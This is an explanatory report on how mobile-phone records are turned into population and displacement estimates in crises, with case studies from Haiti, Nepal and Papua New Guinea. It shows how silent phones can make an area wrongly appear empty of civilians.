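# Phone-Derived Population Estimates and Decisions That an Area Is Empty of Civilians

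## How phone signals become population estimates

Every mobile phone that is switched on leaves traces of where it connects. Since the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers have used those traces to estimate how many people have left a place in a crisis and how many are still there. The method is attractive because phone companies and app makers already hold the data, so nobody has to go and look. An analyst compares phone data from the weeks before an earthquake, flood or invasion with data from the days after it, and uses the change in the number of phones to estimate the change in the number of people. Aid agencies use the results to plan deliveries of food, water and shelter. Armies have adopted the method too. Human Rights Watch (2024) described tools that the Israeli military uses to monitor evacuation in Gaza, partly from phone data.

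All of these uses depend on whether phones disappearing from an area means that the people have left. Often it does. But a phone also disappears when its battery dies, the nearest tower loses power, or its owner makes no calls that day. An aid agency that mistakes missing phones for departed people will send too little to those who stayed. Human Rights Watch was worried that a commander could make the same mistake, conclude that few or no civilians remain, and decide that the area is open to attack. An area is "wrongly judged empty" when the estimate shows few or no people in it but people are there.

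### What the records contain

The most common source is the call detail record, or CDR, which the phone operator creates for billing each time a subscriber makes or receives a call, sends or receives a text, or opens a data session. It holds an identifier for the subscriber, the time, and the cell tower that carried the traffic, but not the content of calls or messages. *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative*, a chapter of a 2026 handbook from the United Nations experts on big data in official statistics (UN-CEBD), explains that the operator therefore learns where a phone is only when its owner uses it. People who seldom use their phones can seem to be missing for long stretches even when nothing is wrong.

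People who seldom make calls are not rare. Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) found in *Improved Response to Disasters and Outbreaks by Tracking Population Movements* that 67% of SIM cards (the chips that tie a phone to a subscription) in Haitian records from 2010 made calls more often than every second day. The other third called less often, and the dataset recorded only calls. Smartphones open data sessions mostly on their own, so where people have them, the gap in recorded activity between frequent and infrequent callers is narrower.

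Signalling data narrow the gap further. An idle phone still exchanges messages with the network when it switches on or off or moves from one tower's range to another's, and operators can log these exchanges every few seconds or minutes. The files are very large, and outsiders get access to them less often than to CDRs. Signalling data also miss phones that have a flat battery or no working tower in range.

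Neither source contains coordinates. Tennekes and Gootzen (2021), in *A Bayesian approach to location estimation of mobile devices*, written at the Dutch statistics office, note that the only location information always present in stored records is which cell served the phone. A cell is the ground that one antenna covers. Antennas on towers and rooftops have a theoretical range of about 30 kilometres, and the small ones inside buildings and along busy streets have a range of about two kilometres. In Haiti, tower areas ranged from roughly one to a hundred square kilometres. Most analysts assign each phone to the ground nearest its tower, but phones do not always use the nearest tower, because rooftop antennas typically point in one direction and cover about a third of a circle, and a cell at full capacity passes traffic to neighbouring cells.

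Tennekes and Gootzen propose working with probabilities instead. They multiply the probability that a phone is in each square of a grid by the probability that a phone in that square would use the cell in question. In their simplified example, an island consists of three squares in a row, with a town in each of the first two and none in the third. One antenna covers the first and second squares, another covers the second and third, and a phone connects to the second antenna. An analyst who starts with no view about where people are will put the phone in the third square with a probability of two thirds. An analyst who starts with a land-use map that puts nobody in the third square will get a probability of zero, even if a thousand phones connect. The calculation will therefore show a square as empty whenever the analyst has assumed that it is. Tennekes and Gootzen mention that a land-use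 map can miss a festival in a quiet meadow, and it can miss a camp of displaced families in a field for the same reason.

Networks can locate a phone more precisely than to a single cell. A 4G network can use the travel time of a radio signal to place a phone in a ring 78 metres wide around the antenna, and combining measurements from several towers ("triangulation") narrows the position to the spot where they agree. But operators usually do not store these measurements, and the readings can vary even when a phone has not moved. Triangulation also needs several working towers within reach. Human Rights Watch expected the inaccuracy of such methods in Gaza to worsen because of the damage to the phone network and the lack of electricity for charging.

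Location data from smartphone apps are much more precise than mobile operators' data, often to within a few metres, because the phone works out its own position from GPS satellites. But they cover fewer people, because the owner must have a smartphone with the right app and let it share location. Battery-saving settings can also interrupt the data. One operator may serve more than half of a country's phone users, while one app may reach only a small fraction of them.

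*Producing population-level estimates of internal displacement in Ukraine* (Iradukunda, Rowe and Pietrostefani, 2025) shows how quickly app data lose track of people. It used locations from 25 million devices between January and August 2022. About 17 million appeared before the Russian invasion and 13 million after it, but only 6 million appeared in both periods, so about 11 million of the first 17 million disappeared from the data. Many owners had fled abroad, but probably not two thirds of the 17 million. Devices also disappear when people replace phones, delete apps or change permissions.

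The remaining source provides only totals, not data on individual phones. Facebook used to let anyone planning an advertisement see how many users were currently in a given area. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2026), in *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics*, collected these totals every day for six places in Gaza until May 2024, when Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped supplying counts by current location. Each total covers users active in the previous 30 days, so someone who lost their connection last week may still be counted. Facebook also masked counts below 1,000, so a district with 900 users left looks the same as a district with none.

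### From phones to people

The conversion starts from a baseline, the period before the crisis whose phone counts and population figures serve as the reference. Flowminder, a Stockholm foundation that does this work for aid agencies, used only the seven days before the earthquake in *Population movements following the Haiti earthquake on 14 August 2021* (2021). *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo, 2026) recommends at least six weeks, excluding public holidays. UN-CEBD's *Policy Applications for MPD* (mobile phone data) also advises a long baseline, which helps to tell residents from visitors. A team working in the first week of a disaster may not have one.

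Analysts assign each phone a home location, which is the tower or area where it most often appears at the end of the day during the baseline period. For the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, Wilson, zu Erbach-Schoenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid and Near Real-Time Assessments of Population Displacement Using Mobile Phone Data*, took the tower of each phone's last call as its location for that day, and its most common daily location as its home. This method filters out occasional trips but not commuters, who may appear near their workplace five days a week. Idzalika and colleagues therefore look at weekends first, and on weekdays do not count a commuter in the usual work town as displaced. In their Philippine case, this rule cut the weekday estimate of displacement by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

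Then come two divisions. The penetration rate is the number of phones in an area divided by the number of people living there. In Port-au-Prince in 2010, Bengtsson and colleagues had 809,573 SIM cards for 2.6 million people, a rate of 31%. The scaling factor is the inverse, the number of people each phone is taken to represent, which in that case was 3.2. Flowminder illustrates it with smaller numbers: if 10 subscribers live in an area of 50 people, the factor is 5, and 5 subscribers who move count as 25 people. The population after the crisis follows by multiplication:

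estimated population now = phones counted now × (baseline population ÷ baseline phones)

Everything in that line except the first term on the right predates the crisis. The analyst assumes that the penetration rate has not changed, and Iradukunda and colleagues state this assumption openly.

UN-CEBD's *Data Quality and Characteristics* sorts the ways in which phone records misrepresent a population into four layers: people without phones, people on other operators' networks, people who rarely use their phones, and SIM cards that do not match people one to one. A scaling factor can correct for all four as they stood during the baseline, but not for any change since then. A test on the baseline itself cannot reveal such a change either. Wilson and colleagues found that their scaled figures for the weeks before the earthquake closely matched the census, but this was to be expected because the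 scaling factors came from census-based population figures.

Some researchers correct phone-based estimates using a population total they trust. Darin and colleagues take Gaza's pre-war population, subtract deaths and departures across the border, and rescale the estimates for each area until they add up to the remainder. Iradukunda and colleagues do something similar with refugee counts. This works well when phone use falls by the same proportion everywhere. When it doesn't, the correction can show people moving between areas when they haven't. Suppose districts A and B each have 10,000 people and 3,800 phones, nobody moves, and a power cut silences half the phones in A. The count is now 1,900 phones in A and 3,800 in B, or 5,700 for 20,000 people, so each phone stands for about 3.5 people. The estimates become about 6,700 people in A and 13,300 in B, as if a third of A's residents had moved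 to B. Darin and colleagues name uneven network damage as a weakness of their approach.

Very small counts cause a different problem. Flowminder left out any group of towers with fewer than 15 active subscribers a day, which is good statistical practice and sensible for privacy. These places are blank on a map, and readers could easily conclude that nobody is there when the population is actually unknown.

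### Where the leavers went, and how many stayed

Phone records are far more useful for finding out where people who left an area have gone than for estimating how many are still there. People tend to confuse these two questions.

To estimate where people went after a disaster, an analyst needs phones that appear in the data both before and after it. If 1,000 phones from a damaged town reappear elsewhere and 400 of them are in the capital, then about 40% of the people who left probably went to the capital. That estimate holds even if thousands more phones went dead, so long as their owners went to the same places in roughly the same proportions. For this reason, Bengtsson and colleagues kept only SIM cards that had made a call in the six weeks before the Haitian earthquake and another in the last month of the study, about four to five months after it. This excluded cards lost in the rubble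 and those of relief workers who arrived later. Wilson and colleagues used a similar filter in Nepal.

That filter removes the cases that matter for counting those who stayed. A phone that has stopped connecting might be under a collapsed building, in a bag on the road, or on a kitchen table in a house without electricity, and the count depends on which. The filter also discards people who arrived after the baseline, though they are just as present as anyone else. A dataset cleaned for the first question should not be used to count those who stayed.

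Idzalika and colleagues handle missing phones more carefully than most. If a phone was in the baseline but no longer appears in the data, they label it "unobservable" and count it as neither displaced nor present. They tested this in Aparri, a Philippine municipality of about 69,000 people, over the 15 days from the landfall of Super Typhoon Nando in September 2025. Each day, between 6.3% and 9.9% of phones appeared in another municipality, and a larger share, between 12.3% and 21.8%, was unobservable.

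The study therefore gives the displaced share as an interval. On Sunday 28 September, 9.2% of Aparri's phones connected from somewhere else and 21.8% did not connect at all, so between 9.2% and 31.0% were displaced. At least 69% of the phones were therefore still in Aparri, and perhaps as many as 90.8%. The interval is this wide even though nearly four in five phones were still connecting. It narrows as more phones reconnect. In the study's wider sample, which included everyone whose phone had been to Aparri during the baseline, about 94% of the phones with a known home connected at least once in the 15 days, but waiting two weeks doesn't help someone who needs to know who is there today.

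Displacement means leaving one's usual home because of danger or damage, whether for the next street or another region, so displaced people may still be in the area. On 24 September the Philippine government counted 10,663 displaced people from Aparri, 15.5% of its population, while the phone estimate was 6.5%. Idzalika and colleagues attribute much of the difference to people who sheltered within the municipality, whose moves their method cannot detect.

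### Two unknowns and one count

The remaining share is the fraction of an area's baseline population that is still there. The obvious way to estimate it is to divide the phones counted now by the phones counted in the baseline. The population figures cancel out of this ratio, so a better census would not improve it. Call the result the apparent remaining share. Its relation to the truth is:

apparent remaining share = true remaining share × visible share

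The visible share is the fraction of phones still in the area that connect and are counted. The apparent share of people remaining is 50% if half the people leave and every remaining phone works, but also if nobody leaves and half the phones go dead. The count reflects the share of people remaining multiplied by the visible share, so neither can be calculated from the count alone.

The identity is exact for phones. It holds for people only if those who stay have as many phones per head as the area had before, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Hosner, Strain-Fajth and Lefebvre (2025), in *Bias estimates for MPD-derived mobility statistics in low-and middle-income countries*, found from surveys in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Ghana that phone users move around more than people without phones. If that also holds for flight from danger, those who leave have more phones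 per head than those who stay.

Suppose an area has 10,000 people and 3,800 phones, so that each phone represents about 2.6 people. If 6,000 people leave with 3,000 of the phones, the 4,000 who stay have 800 phones, or one for every five people. Even with a working network and every battery charged, the phone count has fallen to 21% of its original level, while 40% of the people are still there. If the power then fails and half of the remaining phones go silent, the count drops to 400, about 10.5% of the original. Scaling that up at the original ratio gives an estimate of about 1,050 people, when 4,000 are still there.

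The second figure is the product 0.40 × 0.53 × 0.50. These factors are, in order, the true remaining share, the phone ownership of those who stayed (0.20 per head) relative to the baseline (0.38), and the visible share. Neither error is outlandish by itself, but together they leave nearly three quarters of the people present out of the estimate.

The count of 400 phones is also compatible with very different events:

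| What happened | People still there | Phones still there | Phones counted | Estimated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 leave with 3,000 phones; half of the rest go silent | 4,000 | 800 | 400 | about 1,050 |
| Nobody leaves; nine phones in ten go silent | 10,000 | 3,800 | 400 | about 1,050 |
| Nine people in ten leave with nine phones in ten; the rest all work | about 1,050 | 400 | 400 | about 1,050 |

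The estimate is right only in the last row. If the visible share falls to zero, the count is zero whether the area is empty or holds all 10,000 people.

Following individual phones can narrow the estimate. If the 3,000 phones that left all reappear somewhere else, at most 800 can still be in the area, and the analyst can report an interval, as the Aparri study did. Here it would run from 400 to 800 phones, or 10.5% to 21%. This rules out the second row of the table, which the bare count could not do. But the true figure, 40%, is well above the interval, because the interval accounts for silent phones but not for people who never had a phone. Facebook's totals don't allow even this estimate, since they contain no individual phones to follow. A better estimate requires evidence from outside the phone records, about which towers are running and who can charge a phone, or about the people themselves.

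### When the count is too high

Other errors raise the estimate, most obviously when new people arrive. Suppose that 2,000 people from a worse-hit district take refuge in the example area and bring 1,000 phones, half of which work. The count rises from 400 to 900 and the estimate to about 2,400, but 6,000 people are now present. Soldiers and relief workers add phones too. If an analyst tries to avoid these errors by counting only phones from the baseline, the estimate returns to 1,050.

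SIM cards can also inflate the count. Many countries now have more SIM cards than people, as Idzalika notes, and someone with two cards can appear in the records as two subscribers. The scaling factor corrects for this as long as people's habits stay the same, but in a crisis they may well change. When one network fails, its customers buy cards for the one that still works, and the surviving operator's records show a surge of people into an area that nobody has entered. App data can also count a device twice, when two apps on the same phone both report it.

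Damage can also make phones that still connect appear in the wrong place. After the 2021 earthquake in Haiti, Flowminder warned that saturated or broken cells might have sent calls through towers further away, which would lower the phone count in one area and raise it in another.

People also use their phones more when they are frightened. CDRs cover only phones in use, so someone who used to call twice a week and now calls every evening appears in the records more often without having moved. Flowminder limited this effect by keeping only subscribers who had called often and regularly, which narrowed its sample. In Gaza, Darin and colleagues saw Facebook's penetration rate rise at the very start of the war, which they attributed to the extreme need to communicate, and then fall as the network was damaged. With a fixed pre-war scaling factor, a population that had not moved would have seemed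 to grow and then shrink.

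## Haiti, 2010 to 2021: from a survey check to live estimates

The earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010 drove several hundred thousand people out of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and relief agencies did not know where they had gone. Many agencies relied on figures from the government's National Civil Protection Agency, which were based largely on counts of the buses and ships leaving the city. Bengtsson and colleagues produced their own estimate from the call records of Digicel, the larger of Haiti's two mobile operators, and compared it with the government's figures and a household survey. Later users of the method cited the survey comparison as evidence that it works.

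### Who left Port-au-Prince

Digicel had about 2.2 million subscribers in a country of 10 million people. Its records showed which tower carried each SIM card's first call of the day from 1 December 2009 to 18 June 2010. If a card made no call on a given day, the researchers assumed it was still where it had last appeared. They followed the cards that were in Port-au-Prince on the day of the earthquake, counting each as 3.2 people.

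On 31 January, 19 days after the earthquake, 197,484 of those cards were outside the city, which scales up to 630,000 people. Another 38,729 cards, or about 120,000 people, had come into the city. The net loss was therefore 510,000 people, or 20% of the population before the earthquake. An analyst who followed only the original residents would have put the loss at 24%. After that date the city began to fill up again.

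The Civil Protection Agency put the number of people who had left at 511,405 on 17 February, not far from the phone estimate of 580,000. But the two estimates differed sharply on where those people were. For two departments (Haiti's largest administrative units), Sud and Ouest, the agency's figure was lower than the unscaled number of Digicel SIM cards that had moved there. Unless many people carried several Digicel cards, the agency must have been wrong about both. The agency's count of buses and ships missed anyone who left by car or on foot, so its total may have been close to the phone estimate by luck.

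### What the survey tested

The better comparison came from a United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) survey of 2,500 households in Port-au-Prince. Interviewers asked whether each person had left the metropolitan area after the earthquake, even briefly, and to which department they had gone. By 10 September, 2,921 people in the survey had left.

As the closest match to these people, Bengtsson and colleagues selected SIM cards that were in Port-au-Prince on the day of the earthquake, spent time outside the city, and returned before the records ended in June. Because people may disagree about what counts as leaving "for a short time", they ran the comparison twice, for absences of at least two days and at least seven. Both times, the split between departments looked much like the survey's. They showed the agreement in a chart but did not quantify it.

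Among people who left Port-au-Prince and came back, the phone records gave roughly the right shares for each department. This result is useful because the government's figures had failed that test, but it is narrow. Households that had left for good were not there to interview. Haiti has only ten departments, and an estimate can be right for each of them while getting every neighbourhood wrong. The comparison also covered only people who had left, so it could not test how many had stayed in any part of the city. Bengtsson and colleagues noted that UNFPA had not designed the survey as a validation, and they called for further studies elsewhere.

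The survey can be roughly compared with the phone estimate, though the paper does not do this. The households averaged 4.9 people, so the 2,921 people who left were about 24% of those surveyed. The phone estimate also put 24% of the city's original population outside the city on 31 January. The match is probably a coincidence, because the survey has two opposing errors and nobody knows how nearly they cancel. It counted anyone who had left at any time in eight months, which should give a higher share than a single day does, but it missed people who had not come back, which should give a lower one.

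Outside reviewers were cautious. Gething and Tatem (2011), in *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?*, called the study a valuable proof of concept but noted that phone ownership probably runs lower among women and among poor, rural, young and elderly people, the groups that a disaster may hit hardest. A later systematic review, *The effects of mobile health on emergency care*, rated the study's evidence "very low" on the GRADE scale. That rating makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because GRADE comes from medicine and marks observational studies down from the start.

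### The survival filter

Both comparisons used a dataset that nobody could have had during the emergency, because the study kept only SIM cards used for calls both before the earthquake and between 18 May and 18 June. This left 1.9 million of the 2.8 million SIM cards in Digicel's records. The paper does not report how many of the excluded cards belonged to relief workers, how many were destroyed in the earthquake, and how many were no longer used.

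The filter does little harm to estimates of where people went, but estimates of how many left assume that the owners of the excluded phones moved in the same way as everyone else. Suppose a district had 1,000 phones before the earthquake and 300 of them made no calls afterward. If 140 of the 700 that passed the filter moved away, the estimate is that 20% of people left. The true figure could be anywhere from 14%, if the owners of the other 300 all stayed, to 44%, if they all left.

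On 31 January nobody could have known which phones would be used in May. Even the scaling factor of 3.2 depends on the filter, since it includes only the cards that passed. An analyst working during a crisis has to decide at once whether to count silent phones as gone, count them as still there, or leave them out, and each choice gives a different population estimate. Bengtsson and colleagues could safely leave a silent card at its last known tower because they already knew it would be used again.

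They also suggested a fourth explanation for silent phones, that their owners were dead or buried. The number and location of SIM cards that stopped responding might help to estimate how many people had died, or even to find people buried alive. An analyst who assumed that the owners of these phones had left would conclude that nobody was under the rubble.

Bengtsson and colleagues thought that trouble with charging phones might have biased their results, though they expected generators, long standby times, and the local habit of switching phones off to save power to have reduced the bias. Switching phones off helps a study that looks back over five months, because the phone still has power to make a call later, but it doesn't help a count of who is in a place today.

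According to ACAPS's *Call Detail Records* (2013), a review for aid agencies, the first results from the earthquake came out in May 2010. Wilson and colleagues later judged that too late for the early response. The team was much faster when cholera broke out that October. Within 12 hours of receiving Digicel's data, it sent relief agencies a map of where people from the outbreak area were going.

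To do that it dropped the survival filter and included all 138,560 cards that had called from the area, which had about 649,000 people. About 2.7% of the cards left the area each day, no more than in the month before, despite rumours of a mass flight. Digicel then used the analysis to send health messages to phones that had passed through the area.

ACAPS also described a New Zealand study in which the national statistics agency tracked phones after the 2011 Christchurch earthquake and concluded that call records could not give the actual number of people who had relocated. ACAPS agreed, but thought that rough estimates of scale were feasible, and advised aid agencies that a reasonably reliable answer now is nearly always better than waiting for thorough validation. That advice suits a decision about where to send an assessment team, which can be sent somewhere else the next week, but not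 a decision about whether to shell a district, because the harm from a mistake cannot be undone.

### Hurricane Matthew, 2016

Flowminder grew out of the 2010 work, and by the time Hurricane Matthew hit south-western Haiti on 4 October 2016, it could turn Digicel's records into estimates within days. Its bulletin *Hurricane Matthew* (2016), produced on 26 October, estimated how many people from the three worst-hit departments were away from their home communal section, Haiti's smallest administrative unit, on 24 October. The estimates were 77,500 people from Grande Anse (18%), 132,000 from Sud (17%) and 51,000 from Nippes (15%).

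The filter had changed to count only SIM cards that had made or received a call both before the hurricane and on 24 October. Flowminder could apply this rule the same day, but it excluded every phone that made or received no calls that day. The 18% for Grande Anse is in effect the share of connected phones that were elsewhere, applied to the whole population. That figure would be too high if the silent phones were mostly in wrecked villages whose residents had stayed, and too low if they mostly belonged to people who had fled to places without coverage.

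A companion Flowminder sheet, *Hurricane Matthew* (2016), used information from Digicel's engineers to report that 88.9% of radio cells in Grande Anse, 95.8% in Sud and 97.9% in Nippes were working on 25 October. By then, three weeks after the storm, broken towers could explain only a small part of any fall in phone activity. The sheet warned that people near a working tower might still be unable to call if the network was overloaded, and it had no information about who could charge a phone.

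Flowminder's fuller report, *Haiti* (2016), followed on 24 November. It compared each phone's home location in September with its home location for 16 to 22 November. Most communes (the level between department and communal section) had "more than a 15% loss" of population. But Flowminder calculated that loss from departures alone and mapped arrivals separately. Jérémie and Les Cayes were among the communes with the most departures and also among those with the most arrivals. On its own, the map of departures makes both look much emptier than they were.

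Some of those people would have left anyway. In the commune of Torbeck, weekly departures settled at nearly twice their normal level, so roughly half were ordinary movement. Flowminder told readers not to treat the excess over normal as a count of displaced people, and said that the relative distribution of movement across the country was more reliable than the number for any one area. It also wrote that, in its earlier research in Haiti and Kenya, overall mobility estimates had corresponded well with population-level data. For Haiti, that claim goes beyond what the 2010 survey tested, which was how people who came back had been distributed across departments.

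Other agencies' counts from Matthew could not be used to check Flowminder's estimates because they measured different things. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) counts displaced people through site assessments and surveys called the Displacement Tracking Matrix (DTM). IOM's *Haiti — Hurricane Matthew Displacement Dashboard 1* (2016) recorded 33,578 people in 172 evacuation shelters. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA (2016), put the number displaced at about 175,500. Flowminder's three departmental figures add up to 260,500. The shelter count leaves out people staying with relatives, and the phone estimate includes people on ordinary trips, so the differences between the three figures don't show whether any of them is accurate.

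### Finding displaced people one phone at a time

Flowminder's researchers then tried to separate displacement from ordinary travel. In *Detecting individual internal displacements following a sudden-onset disaster using time series analysis*, Li, Dejby and colleagues (2019) looked for phones that abruptly shifted to a new place in the week after a disaster. They tried the method on the 2010 earthquake, Hurricane Matthew and the 2015 earthquake in Nepal.

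For each phone they found a "reference location", the place where it had appeared on the most days before the disaster. They measured the phone's distance from that place each day, using the closest point if it had made several calls. They smoothed these distances over seven-day windows, which removed weekend trips but kept lasting moves visible as steps. A phone's owner counted as displaced if there was a step within a week of the disaster, the owner stayed away at least three days, and the phone had been at its reference location on at least three days in the week before.

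Many phones make no call on many days, so the researchers filled these gaps with the phone's typical distance over the preceding days, which treated a silent phone as having stayed put. This is reasonable for a day without calls, but it fails when a phone stops working for good. The researchers therefore kept only phones that had made at least one call in every week of the dataset, including the months after the disaster. This is a stricter form of the survival filter. It left 406,546 of the 2.6 million SIM cards from the 2010 earthquake, or 16%. For Matthew, the records held over 19 million cards in a country of about 11 million people, because many Haitians buy a card, use it briefly and throw it away. Only 765,178 of those cards remained, or 4%.

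Among the remaining cards, the method found 37,839 displaced people in 2010 and 51,070 in 2016. The summary table swaps the sizes of the two groups, so its shares of 5% and 13% are unreliable. Using the sizes given in the text, the shares are about 9% and 7%.

Li and colleagues set their rules so that anyone they labelled as displaced almost certainly was. They wrote that this led to "a very high rate of false negatives", meaning displaced people whom the method missed. They had not measured the rate and hoped to do so later. One sign of these missed cases in the 2010 data was that movement dropped while towers were down and jumped when they came back, even among people classed as not displaced. A person without the label may therefore have stayed or left, so subtracting the number labelled as displaced from the population does not show how many stayed.

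A companion paper, *Estimating the Resilience to Natural Disasters by Using Call Detail Records* (2019), followed the same people until their movements returned to normal. Half had reached that point within four to five weeks in all three disasters, but after the 2010 earthquake it took 17 weeks for three-quarters to do so. Li and colleagues cautioned that someone whose movements look normal may still be living in a camp. They also thought that some of the people they counted as displaced were local responders. After Matthew and the Nepal earthquake, about 5% of the moves went from the least affected areas into the worst affected.

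### The earthquake of August 2021

On 14 August 2021 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck the same part of Haiti that Matthew had hit. Six days later Flowminder published *Haiti Earthquake on 14 August 2021* (2021). For each group of neighbouring towers, it compared the number of subscribers making or receiving calls with the usual number for that day of the week since June. On the day of the earthquake, the number in the centre of Les Cayes was more than 70% below normal.

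Flowminder attributed falls like this 70% drop both to residents leaving and to people who would normally have come into the centre staying away, so the town had not necessarily lost 70% of its people. Flowminder also thought that calls rerouted from damaged or overloaded towers might account for the largest increase on the day's map, just north of the town of Camp Perrin.

Facebook's data on whether its users could connect offered a partial check on the network. CrisisReady, a group that analyses such data for disaster response, published daily lists of the worst outages. Its *Disaster Network Situation Report* (2021) recorded no outages around Les Cayes in the first days, so broken towers probably do not explain the fall there, although overloaded ones might. Outages were serious around the town of Jérémie. The nearby communal section of Fond Rouge Dahere had lost coverage in 41% of its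 map squares on 15 August, and neighbouring Fond Rouge Torbeck had lost it in 53% on 19 August.

Flowminder's headline estimate, published in its second report on 27 August, was that 90,000 people in Sud, Nippes and Grande Anse had moved from their usual location. It compared each subscriber's home location in the week before the earthquake with their home location from 21 to 23 August. The estimate included moves of only a few kilometres and moves unrelated to the earthquake. Most moves were short, and commune populations barely changed.

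The figures were extreme in some communal sections. In Bariadelle, in the commune of Dame Marie, 96% of people had moved and the population was down by 67%. Both numbers can be right, because the first includes people who moved within the section and the second accounts for arrivals. By Flowminder's estimate, the section still had a third of its earlier population, although only 4% of people seemed to have stayed put. In Champlois, in Camp Perrin, 80% of people had moved, yet the population had grown by more than 1,000.

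In a footnote to these figures, Flowminder said that values above 80% needed further investigation and might come from network problems or from a small number of subscribers. If the only towers in a section fail and the phones there connect through towers in the next section, every subscriber appears to have left even though they are still at home. Small numbers can exaggerate the effect, because in a group of towers that just meets Flowminder's minimum of 15 active subscribers, each one accounts for about 7% of the total.

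The outages near Jérémie show how hard it is to settle such questions afterwards. Flowminder estimated that 28% of people in Fond Rouge Dahere and 25% in Fond Rouge Torbeck had moved, which looks suspicious next to CrisisReady's figures. But neither section was among the five worst for outages on 20, 21 or 22 August, so most of the damage may have been repaired by the time Flowminder took its second reading. Dame Marie appears on none of the daily lists, but they name only a handful of places, so Bariadelle may have had an unlisted outage or none at all.

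Field teams in the area could have checked the phone estimates. IOM started its tracking in all three departments soon after the earthquake, and reported that downed phone lines had left the town of Petit-Trou-de-Nippes out of contact. Flowminder had estimated that more than half the people in two of the commune's sections had moved. They might have fled, or the damage to communications might have made it look as if they had. A visit would have shown which. But neither organisation appears to have published a comparison of the phone estimates with the field counts. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022), a review of new data sources, repeated Flowminder's figure of 90,000.

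The damage figures suggest that the estimate of 90,000 misses many displaced people. By 25 August the authorities had counted 52,953 collapsed buildings, according to IOM's *DTM Haiti* (2021). If most were homes, with about five people in each as in the Port-au-Prince survey, roughly 265,000 people had lost their homes, nearly three times as many as the phone records showed moving. The gap is too wide to be explained by the rough household size. Many of those people probably slept in a yard, a church or a neighbour's house within reach of the same towers, so the phone records would not show that they had moved.

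Flowminder has since become more careful about how it presents such numbers in Haiti. Flowminder (2023) reported the people displaced by floods that June as subscribers, without scaling them up to the population. In September 2023, during an outbreak of gang violence in the capital, a bulletin on the UN's information site ReliefWeb also counted subscribers. It placed 9,770 displaced subscribers mainly in three neighbourhoods, in line with what IOM's staff had observed, but another 22,000 could not be located precisely. IOM's observations were therefore again a check on where people had gone, this time for fewer than a third of the displaced subscribers. That year Flowminder also ran a phone survey, partly to validate its home locations. Flowminder's *Mobility situation report* (2025), however, gives population estimates, with a note that they are not survey estimates or field observations.

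In Flowminder's *Mobility in crisis*, Yakin Mwanza, who coordinates data and research for the DTM in Haiti, explained that IOM uses the analyses to decide which areas its field teams should assess first. When the records showed Digicel users leaving Port-au-Prince for the south, IOM sent people there to find out who had come and what they needed.

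## Nepal 2015 and Papua New Guinea 2018: fast estimates and a comparison with site surveys

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, aid agencies waited about four months for the first phone-based estimates. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Nepal on 25 April 2015, Flowminder had preliminary estimates in nine days and a full report in thirteen, but nobody tested whether the estimates were right. After the 2018 earthquake in Papua New Guinea, researchers at Pulse Lab Jakarta, a United Nations data laboratory in Indonesia, compared phone estimates with IOM's counts of displaced people and found no clear relationship.

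### Nine days in Nepal

Flowminder was fast mainly because it had already negotiated access to the data. Flowminder and Ncell, Nepal's largest mobile operator, had agreed in December 2014 to prepare for an earthquake, and held their first technical planning meeting a week before the earthquake struck. Ncell gave Flowminder access to its records within six days of the earthquake. Flowminder's analysts worked remotely on a server inside Ncell's data centre and exported only totals. The records covered 12 million phones in a country of 27 million people. In *Remembering 25 April 2015* (2025), Flowminder judged that the work would have been slower without the earlier agreement, if it had been possible at all.

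Nepalis travel a lot in ordinary times, so a count of everyone away from home in May would have included many people who were away for reasons unrelated to the earthquake. Wilson and colleagues therefore used three periods. They used the benchmark period, from 1 January to 7 April, to identify each phone's home location. The comparison period, from 20 to 24 April, showed where the phones were just before the earthquake, and they chose those days to avoid the rush of travel around the Nepali New Year. The focal period was the most recent week of data, updated as new records came in.

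For every pair of districts, they counted the phones that had a home in one and were now in the other. The counts form a table, called a transition matrix, with a row for each place of origin and a column for each destination. They built one table for moves between the benchmark and comparison periods, which they treated as normal movement, and another for moves between the benchmark and focal periods. Then they subtracted the first table from the second:

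above-normal flow from A to B = phones from A found in B after the earthquake − phones from A found in B just before it

If 2,000 phones from Kathmandu were in the district of Chitwan just before the earthquake and 5,000 afterwards, the above-normal flow is 3,000. The subtraction also cancels much of the error in the home locations. For example, a phone on a district boundary that switches between two towers will appear to have moved in both the before and after counts, so the subtraction removes it.

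This works only if the errors and the ordinary travel are the same before and after. Towers failed and Ncell replaced them repeatedly during the period, so the errors probably changed. Ordinary travel also changes with the seasons, and Wilson and colleagues had less than four months of data from before the earthquake, though they would have liked a year or more. By late June they estimated that the Kathmandu valley held nearly 50,000 more people than before the earthquake. They could not tell how much of the increase was seasonal and how much was due to reconstruction work.

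### Scaling the flows

The researchers then had to convert phones into people. They assumed that the share of phones moving between two districts, out of all the phones in both, equalled the share of people moving:

people moving from A to B = phones moving from A to B × (population of A + population of B) ÷ (phones in A + phones in B)

The population figures came from WorldPop, a project that estimates how many people live in each 100-metre square of a country.

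Because the formula pools the two districts, the larger one dominates the result. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people and 500,000 phones, and a rural district has 100,000 people and 20,000 phones. If 4,000 phones move from the rural district to the city, the formula gives about 8,500 people. But the rural district has five people per phone, so if whole families left together, the true figure is 20,000. If 4,000 phones move the other way, the formula again gives about 8,500, close to the true figure of 8,000. The formula was therefore better suited to estimating how many people left Kathmandu than how many villagers fled towards it. Wilson and colleagues noted that nobody knew to what extent family members without phones had moved together with those who had them.

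### The 390,000

The main result was that 390,000 more people than normal had left the Kathmandu valley, mostly for the surrounding districts and the populous south. This figure does not subtract the people who came in. The Nepali Times reported Flowminder's estimates for 1 May as nearly 390,000 people leaving and 247,000 coming in. If both figures treat normal movement the same way, the net loss was about 143,000, but the newspaper did not explain whether normal movement had been subtracted from each.

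Flowminder has also published a higher figure of 500,000 above-normal departures two weeks after the earthquake, both in its account of the first report and in the 2025 retrospective. The dates may explain part of the gap, which is more than a quarter of the smaller figure. Kurt Burja of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, said that his organisation used the first report "right away" in its national assessment of food security. An error of that size is tolerable when assessing which districts to support, since staff can correct it as they go.

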